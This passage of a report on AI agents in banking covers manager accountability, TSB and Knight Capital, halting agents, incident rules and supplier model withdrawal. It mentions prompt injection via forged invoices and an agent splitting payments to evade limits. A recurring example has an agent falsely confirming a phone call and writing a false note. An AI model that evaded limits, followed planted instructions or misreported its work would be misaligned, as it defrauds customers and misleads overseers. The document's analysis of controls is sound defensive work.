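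Monitoring after release should cover the same three things as the tests. Conventional programs can compare the day's account changes with the requests that prompted them, staff can read a sample of the agent's messages, and forbidden or unusual steps can show up in the logs. Some warning signs appear before any money goes missing. If an agent that normally makes nine tool calls per request starts making 15, or the payment system begins to reject more of its calls, something has changed in the agent, its connected systems or the requests it receives.

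The bank should make it easier to reduce an agent's authority than to increase it. An increase should require new evidence and the agreement of someone outside the team that benefits from it. A fixed rule is enough for a reduction. For example, if staff correct more than one proposal in 50 over a day, the system can return the agent to the previous stage that evening, and the committee can discuss the reasons afterwards.

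## TSB's failed migration and the personal accountability of senior managers

Someone at the bank has to decide whether an agent has passed enough tests to handle payments. In the UK, regulators can fine that person for a careless decision, even if a supplier did the testing. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620 for relying too heavily on a supplier's assurance that a new computer platform was ready. The case predates AI agents, but a manager who approves an agent today may also be relying on a supplier's assurance.

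### The supplier's letter

TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept renting Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a version of Sabadell's own platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, known together as SABIS, were to design, build, test and run it. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Abarca, he had been chief executive of the Spanish subsidiary before he joined TSB, so he was now supervising his former company.

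TSB moved most of its systems over one weekend in April 2018. The data arrived intact, but the platform began to fail almost immediately. Customers had trouble using online, mobile and telephone banking, the disruption reached all 550 branches, and some problems lasted for months. TSB could not realistically return to the Lloyds systems. The Bank of England announced in December 2022 that regulators had fined TSB £48.65 million for failures in governance and in managing operational risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Following a joint investigation the PRA and FCA have fined TSB Bank* (2023) reports that £29.75 million was due to the FCA and £18.9 million to the PRA, after a 30% discount for settling.

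TSB had three lines of defence, over 40 reports from consultants, and a 972-page memorandum recommending that the migration go ahead. The weak point was a letter that SABIS sent Abarca on 5 April 2018, about two weeks before the migration. SABIS wrote that it was confident in the platform, although some tests were unfinished, and referred to confirmations that it had received or expected from its most important subcontractors. The PRA found that some of these statements described intentions and expectations, not completed work.

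The Bank of England listed three things that Abarca did not do. One was to ensure that TSB kept reassessing whether SABIS could do the job. TSB had already moved a few services, including the mobile app and cash machines, and had problems with them. A report that Abarca helped produce in October 2017 traced some of the incidents to defects that testing had missed, but TSB still did not formally reassess SABIS.

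Abarca also did not ensure that TSB got enough assurance that SABIS was ready. SABIS was relying on 85 other companies, and he did not check whether SABIS had questioned what the critical ones told it. It was not enough for him to point to contracts that met the PRA's rules. Finally, he did not properly consider whether to investigate further before he assured the board that SABIS was ready. His statement to the board covered the letter in a single paragraph, and the board's papers did not include the letter.

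The notice also records in Abarca's favour that he was instrumental in postponing an earlier migration date and believed throughout that TSB would not migrate until it was ready. The PRA attributed the technical failures mainly to faults in configuration, capacity and coding, but it found him in breach for failing to supervise the supplier properly. He was expected to notice that a letter about readiness contained predictions and to ask for results, though not to find the faulty code himself.

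### How the UK makes one person answerable

The Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to UK banks since March 2016, requires them to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. A bank gives its most important jobs to named people, whom a regulator normally has to approve. Each person has a statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of how these responsibilities fit together. Abarca's statement made him responsible for TSB's information technology and for designing and managing the migration. He and another senior manager divided responsibility for outsourcing, and his share included SABIS.

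Senior managers must also follow conduct rules. The one Abarca broke, Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, requires reasonable steps to ensure that the manager's part of the business complies with regulatory requirements. A separate legal provision, the duty of responsibility, lets a regulator act against a senior manager if it can show all of the following:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
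2. The manager was responsible for the activity in which this happened.
3. The manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

The regulator has the burden of proof. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before the regime began. A bad outcome is therefore not enough to make a manager liable, because a bank can break a rule even when the manager did everything a competent person would have done.

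It is less settled whether a senior manager might be liable for failings by the people below them. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* points out that the PRA's findings concerned Abarca's own conduct, and leaves that question to future cases. A case about an AI agent would probably resemble Abarca's, because the agent cannot commit misconduct, so the regulator would have to look at what the manager did.

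### Delegating to a supplier and to an agent

Abarca's duty continued after TSB gave the work to SABIS. SABIS was contractually responsible to TSB for its subcontractors' work, which might have helped TSB recover money, but TSB and its managers still answered to the regulators. SABIS belonged to the same group as TSB, and the PRA accepted in its notice to TSB that the two companies' commercial interests were substantially aligned, but it still expected TSB to follow the outsourcing rules.

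Delegating to an agent would not end the duty either. PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* notes that the regime has never required senior managers to do everything themselves, and that it already allows for outsourcing and complex technology. The test is how well they oversee the work. An agent has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it, and it cannot hold an approved role.

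If anything, managers bear more of the responsibility when an agent does the work. Most bank staff are personally bound by basic conduct rules, including a duty to act with due skill, care and diligence. A clerk who falsely claimed to have phoned the building firm could be disciplined or dismissed. The rules don't bind an agent doing the clerk's job, so only the people who chose, tested and supervised it can be held responsible.

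A bank that uses a supplier's language model delegates to both the agent and the supplier. This is a risk for senior managers at the many UK firms that rely mainly on suppliers' assurances. Like the SABIS letter, a supplier's statement that its agent "will ask for confirmation before changing a payee" describes only what the supplier expects. The manager needs to know how often the agent asked in tests. Errors during a pilot are comparable to the problems with TSB's mobile app and cash machines, and should lead to a new assessment before the agent gets more authority.

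Suppose the head of payments receives a report that the agent handled 100 varied forged invoices without a mistake. By the rule of thumb for rare errors, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. If 500 forgeries arrived in a year, the agent could miss up to 15 of them, which would cost £720,000 at £48,000 each. A test with 3,000 forgeries and no mistakes would lower that limit to about 0.1%, or one missed forgery every two years. Neither number of tests is automatically reasonable, but a manager needs these figures, not just the words "passed testing", to defend a decision to launch or to require a telephone call first.

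### Who answers for the £48,000?

In the disputed payment to the timber supplier, one agent confirmed a telephone call that never took place, then changed the account number and prepared the payment order. An employee released the money from a screen that did not show the change. A regulator would be unlikely to pursue an individual over one payment of £48,000. If the same weakness let through 200 forged invoices worth £9.6 million in total, the regulator might well conclude that the bank had broken the rules on systems and controls, and look for the managers responsible.

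Several senior managers could be accountable for an AI agent. DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update*, a summary of what the regulators published in 2024, explains that technology, including AI, falls within the responsibilities of the operations chief and the risk chief. Each senior manager is also responsible for the use of AI in their own area, so the head of the payments business is responsible for its use there.

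| Person | What they answer for | Evidence of reasonable steps | The difficult question in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of payments | The decision to use the agent and the process around it | Independent test results read before launch; reports of errors, with the action taken; a dated decision on which steps need a person | Why could the agent confirm its own telephone call? |
| Operations chief | Technology, suppliers and the login system | Checks of the supplier's claims; new tests after each model update; regular reviews of agents' rights | Why did the approval screen hide the new account number? |
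| Risk chief | Limits, and independent challenge to the payments team | Written objections and the replies; a risk rating; a report to the board if the team ignored a serious objection | Did anyone test the agent's error rate and its rights together? |
| Person who approved the agent's rights | Whether this agent should have these rights | The request and its reason; a check on segregation of duties; an expiry date | Why did one login get both rights? |

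The head of payments should be held accountable first. That person's team chose to automate the work and gained from the time saved, and only someone with authority over the whole process could have required a call before any payee change. If the bank has not made the head of payments a senior manager, responsibility moves up to the executive whose statement of responsibilities covers payments.

The operations chief has a good defence if the login system and the model worked as specified and the payments team wrote the faulty check. That defence is weaker if operations staff knew what the approval screen left out. The risk chief is not responsible for running payments and should not be blamed for every payment error. However, a risk chief who approved the agent without asking how it would prove that a call had taken place would struggle to show that they had challenged the proposal much.

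The person who approved the agent's rights is probably a middle manager, so the duty of responsibility would not apply, though the basic conduct rules would. If this person had to approve 60 requests a day with no information about what each agent did, the senior manager in charge of that process has more to explain, even though the approver is easy to blame because their name is on the approval. The employee who released the payment could similarly argue that the screen gave them too little information.

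A bank can name one senior manager for each agent in its inventory, and make sure that person's statement of responsibilities covers the agent, so that executives don't each assume that another tested it. The evidence in the table must also date from the time of the decision, because a justification written after the loss proves little.

### What Parliament asked for and what the FCA has published

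The FCA had already said that the regime would cover agents. In December 2025 its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said that the FCA would use the regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). Another FCA official, David Geale, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that individuals were "on the hook" for harm to consumers through AI. Aveni, a technology supplier, complains in *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026) that the FCA confirmed managers were responsible without explaining what that required of them.

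The Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise financial policy, made a similar complaint on 20 January 2026. Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that the Committee urged regulators to abandon a "wait and see" approach and wanted guidance on how well senior managers need to understand the systems they oversee. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* reported that the Committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on managers' accountability and "the level of assurance" expected from them when AI causes harm.

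*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review commissioned by the FCA's board, agreed in July that the regime should stay. No firm that contributed had argued for changing the regime's model of accountability. Mills set out five levels of autonomy and found that the regime works well at the first three, where AI assists or recommends and a person decides. It is harder to apply at the fourth, where AI prepares an action and a person authorises it. It comes under most pressure at the fifth, where AI acts within limits and a person monitors it. Mills wrote that accountability at this level remains clear but is "harder to exercise".

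Agents that repair payments for an employee to review, like BNY's, are already at the fourth level. Mills recommended that the FCA clarify how managers can demonstrate reasonable steps. He also wanted firms to keep testing systems after launch and to have controls that detect when a system goes outside its expected limits. These suggestions are sensible but leave open how much testing is enough.

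The FCA has published two documents since then. One of them, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), came out on 19 October and collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and its work with firms. In LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins says governance and accountability is one of the collection's three subjects, and it expects closer scrutiny of how firms use AI. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

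On 24 November the FCA followed with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. Some technology companies may also acquire obligations, since Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that products able to arrange borrowing or payments for consumers could fall within financial regulation. A bank's managers would then be dealing with a regulated company, but after TSB they could hardly treat that status as proof that the company's agent was ready.

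The FCA could reasonably give examples instead of a fixed standard. If it required 3,000 test runs, banks would do exactly 3,000, even for an agent whose connected systems had just changed. But the Committee asked about the level of assurance, and managers need at least some worked examples that show how much evidence is enough. Describing two similar agents, one with adequate evidence and one without, would help them more than another reminder that they are accountable.

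### Other countries' approaches

Other financial centres also name responsible managers, but with different legal force:

| Place | Who is named | Legal force | Main consequence for the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Approved senior managers with statements of responsibilities | Law and binding rules | Fine or ban |
| Hong Kong | Managers in charge of eight core functions at securities firms, including technology and risk | The regulator's licensing requirements, since 2017 | Discipline under securities law |
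| Singapore | Senior managers responsible for core functions | Guidelines, in effect since 2021 | No penalty for breaching the guidelines alone |
| Australia | Registered "accountable persons" | Law, applied to banks since March 2024 | Disqualification and loss of deferred pay |
| United States | No equivalent general list | Enforcement powers used case by case | Fine, removal or ban |

Hong Kong's arrangement for holding senior managers accountable covers banks mainly in their securities business, so it would fit an agent that settles trades better than one that pays suppliers. In Singapore, an examiner could use the accountability guidelines together with the new AI guidelines to ask which senior manager is responsible for a particular agent and what testing that person has seen.

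Australia's law is the most directly useful for governing agents. Its reasonable steps include safeguards against inappropriate delegation, and whether delegation is appropriate is the central question when a bank lets software change account numbers. The law also makes executives who share a responsibility jointly accountable for it, so two of them could not each blame the other for leaving an agent untested.

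US regulators can punish individual bankers even though the US has no equivalent regime. In 2020 the OCC banned John Stumpf, a former chief executive of Wells Fargo, from banking and fined him $17.5 million over the bank's sales practices, far more than Abarca paid. But US regulators usually have to work out afterwards who was responsible for what. BNY gives each of its digital employees a human manager, which may make that easier, but this is the bank's own arrangement, not an approved role with a statutory duty.

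### Whether anyone is really responsible

Some philosophers argue that machines that act unpredictably create a "responsibility gap", because nobody intended the harm or could have foreseen it. Mills cites Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who divide the problem into several gaps, including culpability (whether anyone deserves blame) and public accountability (whether anyone has to explain what happened). The UK regime largely closes the public accountability gap, because the regulator knows whom to ask before it knows whether anyone was at fault.

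The law does not close the first gap, and it probably shouldn't. Even if the head of payments tested the agent thoroughly, kept its permissions narrow and acted on every warning, the agent could still make an error for which nobody deserves a fine. The bank can compensate the building firm even if no manager is fined. Punishing a manager anyway would require managers to guarantee that agents make no errors, rather than take reasonable steps to prevent them, and sensible people would refuse the job or refuse to use agents.

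A manager does not need to predict an agent's particular mistakes to answer for them. Managers' stronger complaint is that they cannot foresee these mistakes. An agent may split a payment to get around a limit, for example, or handle a "close match" differently after a weekend update. But if an agent gets 1% of its 2,000 daily payments wrong, a manager who has seen the error rate can expect about 20 errors tomorrow without knowing which payments they will affect. Similarly, a manager may not foresee the wording of a hidden instruction, but such attacks are well known, and limits on payees and amounts work whatever the wording.

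The complaint is stronger when the manager could not have obtained the information, for example because a supplier changed a model without notice or refused to disclose its test results. Even then, the manager can restrict what the agent is allowed to do. The FCA says in its enforcement guidance that it will not judge managers with hindsight. This offers some protection, but after a £9.6 million loss it will seem obvious to everyone that someone should have made the telephone call.

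The argument that the law already names someone responsible also depends on enforcement. According to Macfarlanes, the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers as of April 2022. Abarca was fined five years after TSB's customers lost access to their accounts. Mills suggests that personal accountability could restrain firms that would otherwise treat fines as a cost of rapid growth. For that to work with agents, managers would have to believe that a regulator will ask for their evidence while they are still in the job. The FCA could do this during ordinary supervision by choosing a few payments agents and asking the senior manager responsible for each to explain what it is allowed to do, how often it fails and what would make them switch it off.

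## Knight Capital's 45 minutes and the containment of failing agents

A manager who knows when an agent should be switched off also needs a way to do it quickly. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had no quick way to stop its software on 1 August 2012, when a faulty release sent millions of unintended orders into the stock market in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The software was ordinary code that followed fixed steps, not an AI agent.

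### One server out of eight

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a scheme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code for it. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It also reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

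Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it. In July 2012, a technician installing the new code missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody checked it.

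When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the switch started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a counter to stop it. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this on to SMARS. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

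Between about 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account, but it mixed trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy.

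The technology team then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so orders on those servers began to activate Power Peg too.

### The limits Knight needed

The SEC's market access rule had applied to brokers since July 2011. It requires automatic limits on the orders they send to exchanges, as well as written procedures and regular reviews.

| What the rule required | What Knight had |
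|---|---|
| Block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit | A $2 million limit on the account that filled up, with no link to anything that could stop orders |
| Block orders with the wrong price or size, and apparent duplicates | Checks before orders reached SMARS, but no adequate check on what left it |
| Document the controls and set procedures for managing the risk | An incomplete description, no procedure for halting SMARS and no guidance for staff in an incident |
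| Review the controls regularly, with a yearly certificate from the chief executive | Reviews that did not consider a fault in SMARS, and a certificate that mentioned only "processes" |

Automatically enforcing the account limit would have helped most. Knight had set the limit at $2 million, but SMARS could exceed it and keep trading. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups already had one for certain strategies.

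Knight had a warning before the 2012 failure. In October 2011, a trading desk left test data in its system after a weekend exercise, used it to quote prices on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement over the 2012 failure, its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

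According to the SEC's order, double-checking the installation could have prevented the event. Banks should check installations, but the next fault will probably have a different cause. A limit on orders leaving SMARS would have contained the damage whether the cause was an old function, a typing error or an attack.

### What differs when the software can adapt

Power Peg repeated one mistake and would have had no other way to trade if the exchange connection had refused its orders. An agent whose payment is refused may try something else, such as splitting the payment, using a different tool or asking another agent to send the money. Repeated refusals should therefore count as a warning. For example, the software could end the agent's session after three refused tool calls in one case and pass the case to a clerk.

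A more ordinary problem is an agent that pays the £48,000 invoice twice because the payment system is slow. The bank can prevent this by attaching a unique reference to each payment and having the payment system ignore a second order with the same reference. Conventional code should create the reference from the invoice and the supplier's record, because an agent that restarts the case might generate a new one.

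An agent's mistakes can also be harder to recognise than Knight's. An alarm for unusual speed would catch four million trades in 45 minutes, but an agent that accepts one forged invoice a day looks as if it is doing its job. Somebody would find the forgeries only by comparing payments with independent evidence of what customers had asked for.

Agents' slowness is an advantage here. A tool call often takes seconds, so a single agent cannot approach 1,500 payments a second. Running many copies or giving an agent a tool that pays a whole batch at once reduces that advantage.

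### Stopping an agent within a stated time

Permission limits cap what an agent can pay out before anyone notices a problem. The loss continues after that, while staff decide what to do and the halt takes effect:

loss before the halt = money leaving per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes for the halt to work)

If a bank runs 20 copies of an agent that can each pay out at most £60,000 an hour, together they can send £20,000 a minute. If staff need ten minutes to detect a fault and 15 to decide what to do, and the halt takes five minutes to work, the bank could lose £600,000. An automatic rule that halts the agents as soon as the fault is detected would remove the 15 minutes and halve the loss.

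Knight's staff looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. The SEC concluded that the staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. In a bank, the employee on duty should be able to halt an agent before anyone understands the fault. Managers have to accept some false alarms, because an employee who gets into trouble for one will wait longer next time.

The halt should act on the systems the agent uses. A message telling the agent to stop only adds to the text it reads, and the agent will not read it while waiting for a tool to reply. Revoking the agent's access tokens and blocking its service identity in the payment system works whatever the model writes next. The bank must also freeze the orders the agent has already queued and stop any agents it has passed work to.

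A bank could set a target for how quickly it can stop an agent, such as 60 seconds from the halt order until the payment system rejects the agent's calls, and test it every month. Some tests should run at the busiest time of day, since Knight's monitoring screen was least reliable when trading was heaviest.

Banks also need to test reversals, as Knight's seven good servers showed. If a bank responds to a fault by restoring last month's instructions, those instructions may not fit this month's tools. For example, they might have been written when the name check returned only "match" or "no match", and say nothing about a "close match". Staff should halt the agent first and restore an older version only after testing it.

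### A request cut off halfway

A halt can itself leave a mess, because the agent may be partway through changing several systems. The consequences for the building firm's request depend on when the halt comes:

| Moment of the halt | What remains | What could go wrong next | How to repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the agent changes the payee | A new account number and no payment order | The firm's own staff pay the new account | Restore the old number until someone rings the firm |
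| After it queues the order | An order waiting for release | An employee releases it, or a clerk creates a second one | Freeze the order and attach it to the case |
| While it releases the order | No reply from the payment system | A clerk assumes that the payment failed and sends it again | Ask the settlement system before doing anything |
| Before it writes the case file | A completed payment with no explanation | The firm asks again and the bank pays twice | Rebuild the file from the systems' own logs |

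If the email was forged, the most dangerous time to halt the agent is right after it changes the payee. No money has moved, so the incident appears to be over, but the fraudster's account number is still in the customer database.

Databases have long been able to group changes so that either all take effect or none do. That would work for changes within one database, but not for a telephone call or a payment through another institution's system. For those, conventional code can record each intended step before the agent takes it, along with the old value and the action that would undo the change. After a halt, staff can use these records to list every unfinished case.

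When a bank stops an agent it no longer trusts, a clerk or a conventional program should resolve the unfinished cases. If the stop is for planned maintenance, the agent can reasonably finish its current cases first, which leaves fewer to resolve afterwards.

### Keeping payments moving without the agent

The bank also needs people who can take over. If the agent handles 2,000 requests a day and a clerk needs 12 minutes for each, replacing it takes 400 hours of work a day, or about 53 people working seven and a half hours. A bank that has kept only 15 trained clerks can handle about 560 requests a day, so its backlog grows by about 1,440 a day.

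Fifteen clerks may still be enough if only 500 of the requests are urgent and somebody has decided in advance how to identify them. The clerks also need working logins and regular practice. Manual work is not automatically safe. Citigroup's $81 trillion error began when an employee had to work on a rarely used back-up screen.

Without a workable fallback, managers will hesitate to stop a suspect agent, because stopping it also stops customers' payments. Each minute of hesitation can cost £20,000.

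### Which rules apply to the error

Operational risk rules sort losses by cause. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, has seven types of loss event, and five of them could apply to a version of the timber supplier's invoice:

| What happened | Basel event type |
|---|---|
| A fraudster's forged email, with or without hidden text, led the agent to pay the wrong account | External fraud |
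| An employee planted an instruction so that the agent would pay a friend | Internal fraud |
| The agent confused two suppliers or paid twice | Execution, delivery and process management |
| The language model was unavailable and the bank paid late | Business disruption and system failures |
| The bank rejected the firm's complaint because of the agent's false note | Clients, products and business practices |

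The other two types cover employment practices and damage to physical assets. A loss caused by an agent that splits a payment to get around a limit is harder to classify. Internal fraud includes getting around company policy, but it requires an intentional act involving someone inside the firm, and an agent is not a party in that sense. The loss fits better under execution, where Basel's examples include the misoperation of a model or system.

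Because losses are classified by cause, one badly designed agent could produce losses under all five headings, perhaps without making any single total look alarming. Banks should also record which agent was involved in each loss.

Resilience rules are meant to keep services running. In the UK, a bank identifies its important business services and sets an impact tolerance for each, which is the longest disruption it says it can tolerate. Since March 2025, banks have had to be able to stay within these tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. The tolerance applies to the service, such as business payments, not to the agent. A bank that can hand the agent's work to clerks within an hour could lose the agent for a week without breaching the tolerance.

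Time is a poor measure of the harm done by an agent that works quickly and pays the wrong people. The UK rules allow banks to add other measures, such as the number of customers affected or the value of payments, and a bank that uses payment agents should do so.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, has separate categories for technology incidents, payment-related incidents and significant cyber threats. Banks must report "major" incidents, which are those that affect critical services and cross at least two thresholds. The thresholds include costs above €100,000, more than 10% of the service's customers affected, more than two hours of downtime for a critical function, and serious damage to the accuracy of data. An incident that affects critical services can also count as major without crossing two thresholds if it involves malicious access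 that could lead to data losses.

It is unclear whether that last condition covers prompt injection. A fraudster who hides an instruction in an invoice never logs in to the bank, but influences an agent that is logged in. If supervisors treat this as unauthorised access, one invoice could be a major incident; otherwise, the bank has to count costs and customers to decide whether it is.

DORA also requires banks to add up recurring incidents with the same apparent root cause that happen within six months of each other. This suits agents, since one faulty instruction can cause many errors that are each too small to report. A bank must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final one within a month after that.

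US banks must notify their main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer-security incident has occurred. The incident need not be an attack, but it must have actually harmed a system or its information. It must also have materially disrupted the bank's services or an important business line, or be reasonably likely to do so. The table shows how three versions of the invoice case would probably fare if similar banks in each place faced them:

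| Rules | One misdirected payment of £48,000 | 200 such payments, £9.6 million in all | Agent unavailable for two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK impact tolerance | No breach | A breach only if the bank also set a measure such as value | A breach if the clerks cannot keep the service within its tolerance |
| DORA | Probably not major | Probably major, because of the cost and the false payee records | Major if enough customers cannot pay |
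| US 36-hour notice | No notice | Perhaps no notice from a very large bank | Notice if a material share of customers cannot pay |

Notice periods generally start when the bank knows about an incident or has assessed it. Ninety-seven unread warning emails might never start the 36-hour period, so a bank with poor monitoring can meet the deadline and still tell its regulator very late. Supervisors should ask when the first warning arrived as well as when the bank made its assessment.

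### When the supplier withdraws the model

An agent can also stop working when nothing inside the bank has gone wrong. On Friday 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's two most advanced models, three days after their release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order required the company to keep foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, the company suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 slightly earlier.

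Few banks can have moved payments to models that were three days old, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. The same order could have been much more serious a year after release. With 15 clerks and no substitute model, the bank in the earlier example would have built up a backlog of about 17,000 requests over the 12 full working days before access returned.

Better checks on Anthropic would not have given a bank any warning. The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic tested less capable models and found that they could identify the same software vulnerabilities. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the resulting US arrangements a de facto licensing system and notes that the government has not published its framework, so outsiders do not know which models it covers. A bank therefore cannot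 tell which of its agents depend on a model that might be withdrawn.

Fable 5 also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had added a stricter safety filter, which flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If a bank used Fable 5 to find flaws in its code, a different model might now do part of the work. Anthropic notifies users when this happens, but the bank's earlier tests would not cover the two models working together. A bank should retest an agent after an interruption like this, even if the model's name has not changed.

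The obvious precaution is to have a second model ready, preferably from another supplier, and to test it separately with the bank's instructions and tools. A cheaper option is to give the substitute fewer rights. It could read requests and draft payee changes while clerks do the rest. Together they would handle more work than clerks alone, and the bank would not have to trust a barely tested agent with payments.

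On 11 September 2026, US regulators proposed to replace their 2023 guidance on suppliers. The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC issued the earlier guidance, and the regulator of credit unions has joined them in the new proposal. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when they carry out regulated banking activities. The proposed guidance is not binding and would give banks more freedom to judge the risks themselves. Comments are open until 16 December, a month later than first planned, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

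Some of the proposal would help banks that buy AI. Under the proposal, other evidence can make up for a young supplier's short history or inability to share everything a bank requests. Banks could also assess suppliers jointly, which makes sense for language models because many banks rent the same few and would otherwise repeat each other's basic tests.

The proposed definition of a higher-risk supplier is weaker. The 2023 guidance called for closer oversight of suppliers whose failure would significantly affect customers. The new test is whether a disruption could cause a non-trivial breach of the law or material harm to the bank's finances. A model outage that delayed thousands of customers' payments for two days might do neither at a large bank. The proposal also suggests that banks need not keep extensive lists of low-risk suppliers, such as those that help with clerical tasks. Many agents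 do clerical work, and a bank could easily leave out a supplier whose agent reads invoices and changes account numbers. The final guidance should restore the effect on customers as a test and state that a supplier with access to payments or payee records cannot be treated as low-risk.

In October, Anand and colleagues reported for Reuters that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks about their use of advanced AI. Their sources said the questions included whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems and whether they used technology developed in China. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. A senior executive at a large European bank feared potentially major damage to banking and markets within six months. These accounts come from unnamed people and describe worries rather than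 losses, but they show that supervisors now treat recovery from AI failures as an immediate task.

A bank can protect itself from a supplier's withdrawal by downloading a model and running it on its own computers. But the best models available for download are Chinese, so the question about Chinese technology complicates the choice of a substitute. A US bank might do better with an older American model that it can run itself. The older model may be less capable, but it only has to read invoices and prepare work for clerks until the main model is available again.

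## Payments by customers' own agents

Customers choose their own AI agents without asking the bank, which can switch off only the agents it runs itself. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr said in a speech on 16 November 2026 that major banks had found AI agents trying to act in retail customers' accounts (Barr, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The banks could not verify that the agents were genuine, that the customers had consented, or that the actions matched the customers' instructions.

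Charles (2026) reports in *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* that Barr did not name the banks. The headline is stronger than what Barr said. When a bank can't verify an agent, it doesn't know whether the agent belongs to a thief or is doing exactly what the customer asked, but it still has to decide whether to let the agent continue.

Barr called for strict authentication, explicit consent for specific actions, technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on both rules and values. A bank or card network can enforce most of these from outside the agent. Constraints based on values are harder to enforce because they depend on how a developer trained the model, which the bank or network can't tell from a payment request.

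### Bank runs in minutes

Barr also warned that agents could speed up bank runs. An agent could detect a better interest rate, or a sign that the bank was in trouble, and move a customer's money at once. If many agents did this, Barr said, a run could unfold in minutes and overwhelm both the bank's cash management and the regulators.

Runs are already fast. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew more than $40 billion in a day, without agents. But Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make it unlikely that agents will soon sweep consumers' deposits out of their banks. Much depends on how many customers give their agents this power:

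deposits that leave = total deposits × share held by customers with agents × share of those agents that may move money alone × share that react

Suppose a bank holds £20 billion of deposits. Customers with agents hold 10% of the money, half of them let the agent move it without asking, and 80% of those agents respond to the same news by moving it to other banks. The bank loses £800 million, or 4% of its deposits, in an afternoon. It could probably pay that, although international liquidity rules assume that stable, insured retail deposits shrink by about 5% over 30 days of stress. If customers with agents held 60% of the money, the bank would lose £4.8 billion.

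The 80% is a guess, but agents may well react alike. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports a similar point from Barr, that traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data could all respond to news in the same way. Customer inertia may also fade, because a customer who has an agent needs to overcome it only once.

Banks can slow agents down by limiting how much an agent may transfer in a day or by requiring the customer's approval for large transfers. Banks should set these limits in advance, because suddenly tightening them during a run would confirm customers' fears.

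### Following one purchase

Shopping is a more ordinary use of customers' agents. Suppose a customer tells an agent on Monday to "buy a flight to Lisbon under £300 this week". At 3 a.m. on Wednesday, while she is asleep, the agent finds a seat for £286. It has permission to use her card.

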